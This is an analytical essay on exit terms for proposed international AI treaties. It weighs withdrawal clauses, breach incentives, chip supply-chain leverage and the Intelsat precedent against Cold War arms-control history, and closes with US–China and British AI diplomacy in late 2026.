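McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that the United States should accept no binding limits on its AI industry. They think that states cheat when their security is at stake, that such agreements would never bind authoritarian countries, and that rivals would use the time to catch up with the United States or overtake it.

They are right that a training limit would probably shrink a lead of a few months, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up the American lead. But the claim that such agreements never bind authoritarian countries is too strong. Japan built no new battleship while the naval treaty lasted, and nobody has shown that Russia exceeded New START's warhead limit by more than a small number. In both cases the weaker power had good reasons to want the stronger one limited, and China might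 have the same reasons in AI.

Whether the United States would sign depends mostly on how dangerous it believes superintelligence is. A government convinced that superintelligence would probably kill everyone would see the freedom to build it as harmful, so it would lose nothing it wants by accepting terms that disable a departing state. It might even prefer such terms, because they would also bind a later government that did not share its fears.

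A government that is only moderately worried would be much more reluctant. It might accept if it expected China to overtake it, since the same terms would then disable China. Estimates of the US lead range from a few weeks to eight months, so neither country can be sure who will be ahead in three years, and that uncertainty makes a mutual restriction more attractive to both. But if the United States were confident of its advantage in chips, it would have little reason to agree.

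Terms that disable a departing state may also lead it to break the treaty instead of withdrawing. Suppose freedom from the treaty is worth 50 to a new government if it keeps its chips, but only 5 if it gives them up. The government would lose 30 by withdrawing lawfully and 45 by breaking the treaty. Under the MIRI draft, it would have to give up its chips to withdraw, which would leave it 25 worse off. Breaking the treaty and keeping the chips would leave it 5 better off, so it would do that. If a milder clause let it withdraw with its chips, it would be 20 better off withdrawing, so it would give notice and the other parties would have 12 months' warning.

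The stricter clause is better only if the leading state would lose more than 50 by breaking the treaty, which probably requires either reliable locks on its chips or a believable threat to destroy its data centres. Without either, the clause may work quite well on medium-sized countries that depend on imported chips, but it makes a sudden breach more attractive than an orderly exit for the United States or China.

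### Leaving out the withdrawal clause

Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically build frontier AI. The clause exists to let members respond to such a country. Without that danger, it would mainly help a member that wanted to get ahead of the others. Finke also cites the relative success of the naval treaty, which did not allow ordinary withdrawal for most of the time it was in force, and the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT.

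A ban on withdrawal suits a five-year agreement better than a permanent one, because a government may find it much easier to give up its right to leave for five years than permanently.

Finke also gives reasons for doubt. Governments may change their views on AI faster than on most subjects, so they will probably want a plausible way out before they join. A party that feels trapped is more likely to break the agreement, especially when nobody can switch off its chips.

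In the year-three example, if the agreement has a withdrawal clause, the United States leaves early when b is above 1.25. Without the clause, it can only break the agreement or wait two years for it to lapse. If it loses 45 by breaking the agreement and is free immediately, it does so when b is above about 1.67. Dropping the clause therefore holds it for two more years if b is between 1.25 and about 1.67. But if it loses only 30 by breaking the agreement, the same as by withdrawing, the clause makes no difference, because the United States would rather break the agreement and be free four months sooner.

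Dropping the clause would also leave governments a legal argument for withdrawing. Finke thinks an outside country's sudden progress could count as a fundamental change of circumstances. A government that wanted to leave would make that argument, and the other parties would have no notice period in which to prepare.

It is uncertain whether an outsider could catch up. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China alone stopped, the next competitor would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years. That is well within Finke's five-year term, so a two-country agreement would need either a withdrawal clause or a reliable way to restrain everyone else. Outsiders would be less of a threat to an agreement that also included the NATO countries and controlled chip exports.

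### Where the Cold War comparison fails

The earlier cases suggest that a powerful state loses fairly little by leaving a treaty, and mostly later, through retaliation, worse relations and fewer agreements. AI could make these later losses matter even less, because if a few months of unrestricted development gave one country a decisive advantage, it might no longer need the cooperation of the countries it had offended. Finke observes that reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trading with each other, and that nobody knows whether they will.

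The model also treats each month of freedom from the treaty's limits as equally valuable. That was reasonable for missile limits, which took years to exceed by much. In AI, the first few months might be worth more than all the rest, particularly if AI systems begin to do most of the research on their successors. A notice period would then protect the other states more than its length suggests, and the leading state would have more reason to ignore it. In 1972 the United States led the Soviet Union in multiple-warhead missiles by about five years, so six months' notice took up a tenth of its lead. Twelve months' notice would outlast a seven-month lead in AI.

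Governments also controlled the nuclear arsenals, whereas private companies build most advanced AI and would prepare for the end of a treaty whether or not their government asked them to. Finke warns that developers who were confident that an agreement would lapse could spend its last months getting ready, and that everyone with an interest in the decision would know exactly when to lobby. An expiry date could therefore weaken the limits before the treaty ended. It would also make a lapse easier for the leading state's government, which could leave its companies to restart the restricted work.

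Research restrictions would slow the companies more than a cap on training would. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year, according to estimates that Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued for three years under Finke's cap, a training run at the limit would achieve as much as one with 27 times the computing power would have at the start. Companies would lose less by complying, and they would leave the treaty with far better methods. Under a research ban that worked, they would have to restart with roughly the methods they had when the treaty began. But a ban on research is much harder to verify than a limit on large computers, since a few people may be enough to develop a promising new idea.

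The leading state is more exposed to pressure from foreign suppliers than it was in the Cold War. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, as MIRI explains. Forethought suggests that countries in this supply chain could threaten to withhold chips or machines from the United States, or to sell them to China instead. The United States has no other supplier for ASML's machines, whereas the Soviet Union could replace American grain with grain from other countries.

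Such a threat would raise W for the United States by adding a material loss to the diplomatic one. It would work slowly, though, because chips already installed keep running. So it could hurt a country that planned to compete for five years after leaving, but do very little to one that expected to finish in six months. The suppliers also depend on the United States for customers and defence, so they would hesitate to use the threat. And Forethought leaves Taiwan, where TSMC has its main factories, out of the founding group in the hope of persuading China to join.

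The history of Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global satellite communications network, suggests a way to use this dependence. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States accepted interim terms in 1964 that gave it 60.1 per cent of the votes and included a promise to negotiate definitive terms later. The United States expected the later terms to be less favourable, but it accepted a fixed renegotiation in return for a quick start on good terms. From 1973, the definitive terms capped the American share at 40 per cent.

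The United States still needed its partners in 1973, partly because a satellite network is of little use without ground stations in other countries. Today it depends on its allies even more for advanced chips, but that could change by the time an AGI project reached its own renegotiation, for which Forethought's text puts the deadline as late as five years after AGI exists. By then AGI might have helped the United States make the machines it once had to buy, leaving its partners with much less to bargain with. They would be better off with an earlier date, before anyone knew which country would benefit most.

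### The talks in December 2026

Governments have not yet begun negotiating such clauses. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and that, according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

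US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026).

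Neither the US–China talks nor the British proposal has produced a public text with a duration, an extension rule or a withdrawal right. If the Manchester Compact turns out to be a political declaration, it will not need these terms, because any government could abandon it immediately, as Reagan did with the SALT II limits.

MIRI outlines a path to its treaty that starts with joint declarations, moves to secure channels between officials, and only then to negotiated limits on training. The United States and China have started on the first two. Exit terms will matter when they reach the third, and by then each side will know better whether it expects to be ahead.
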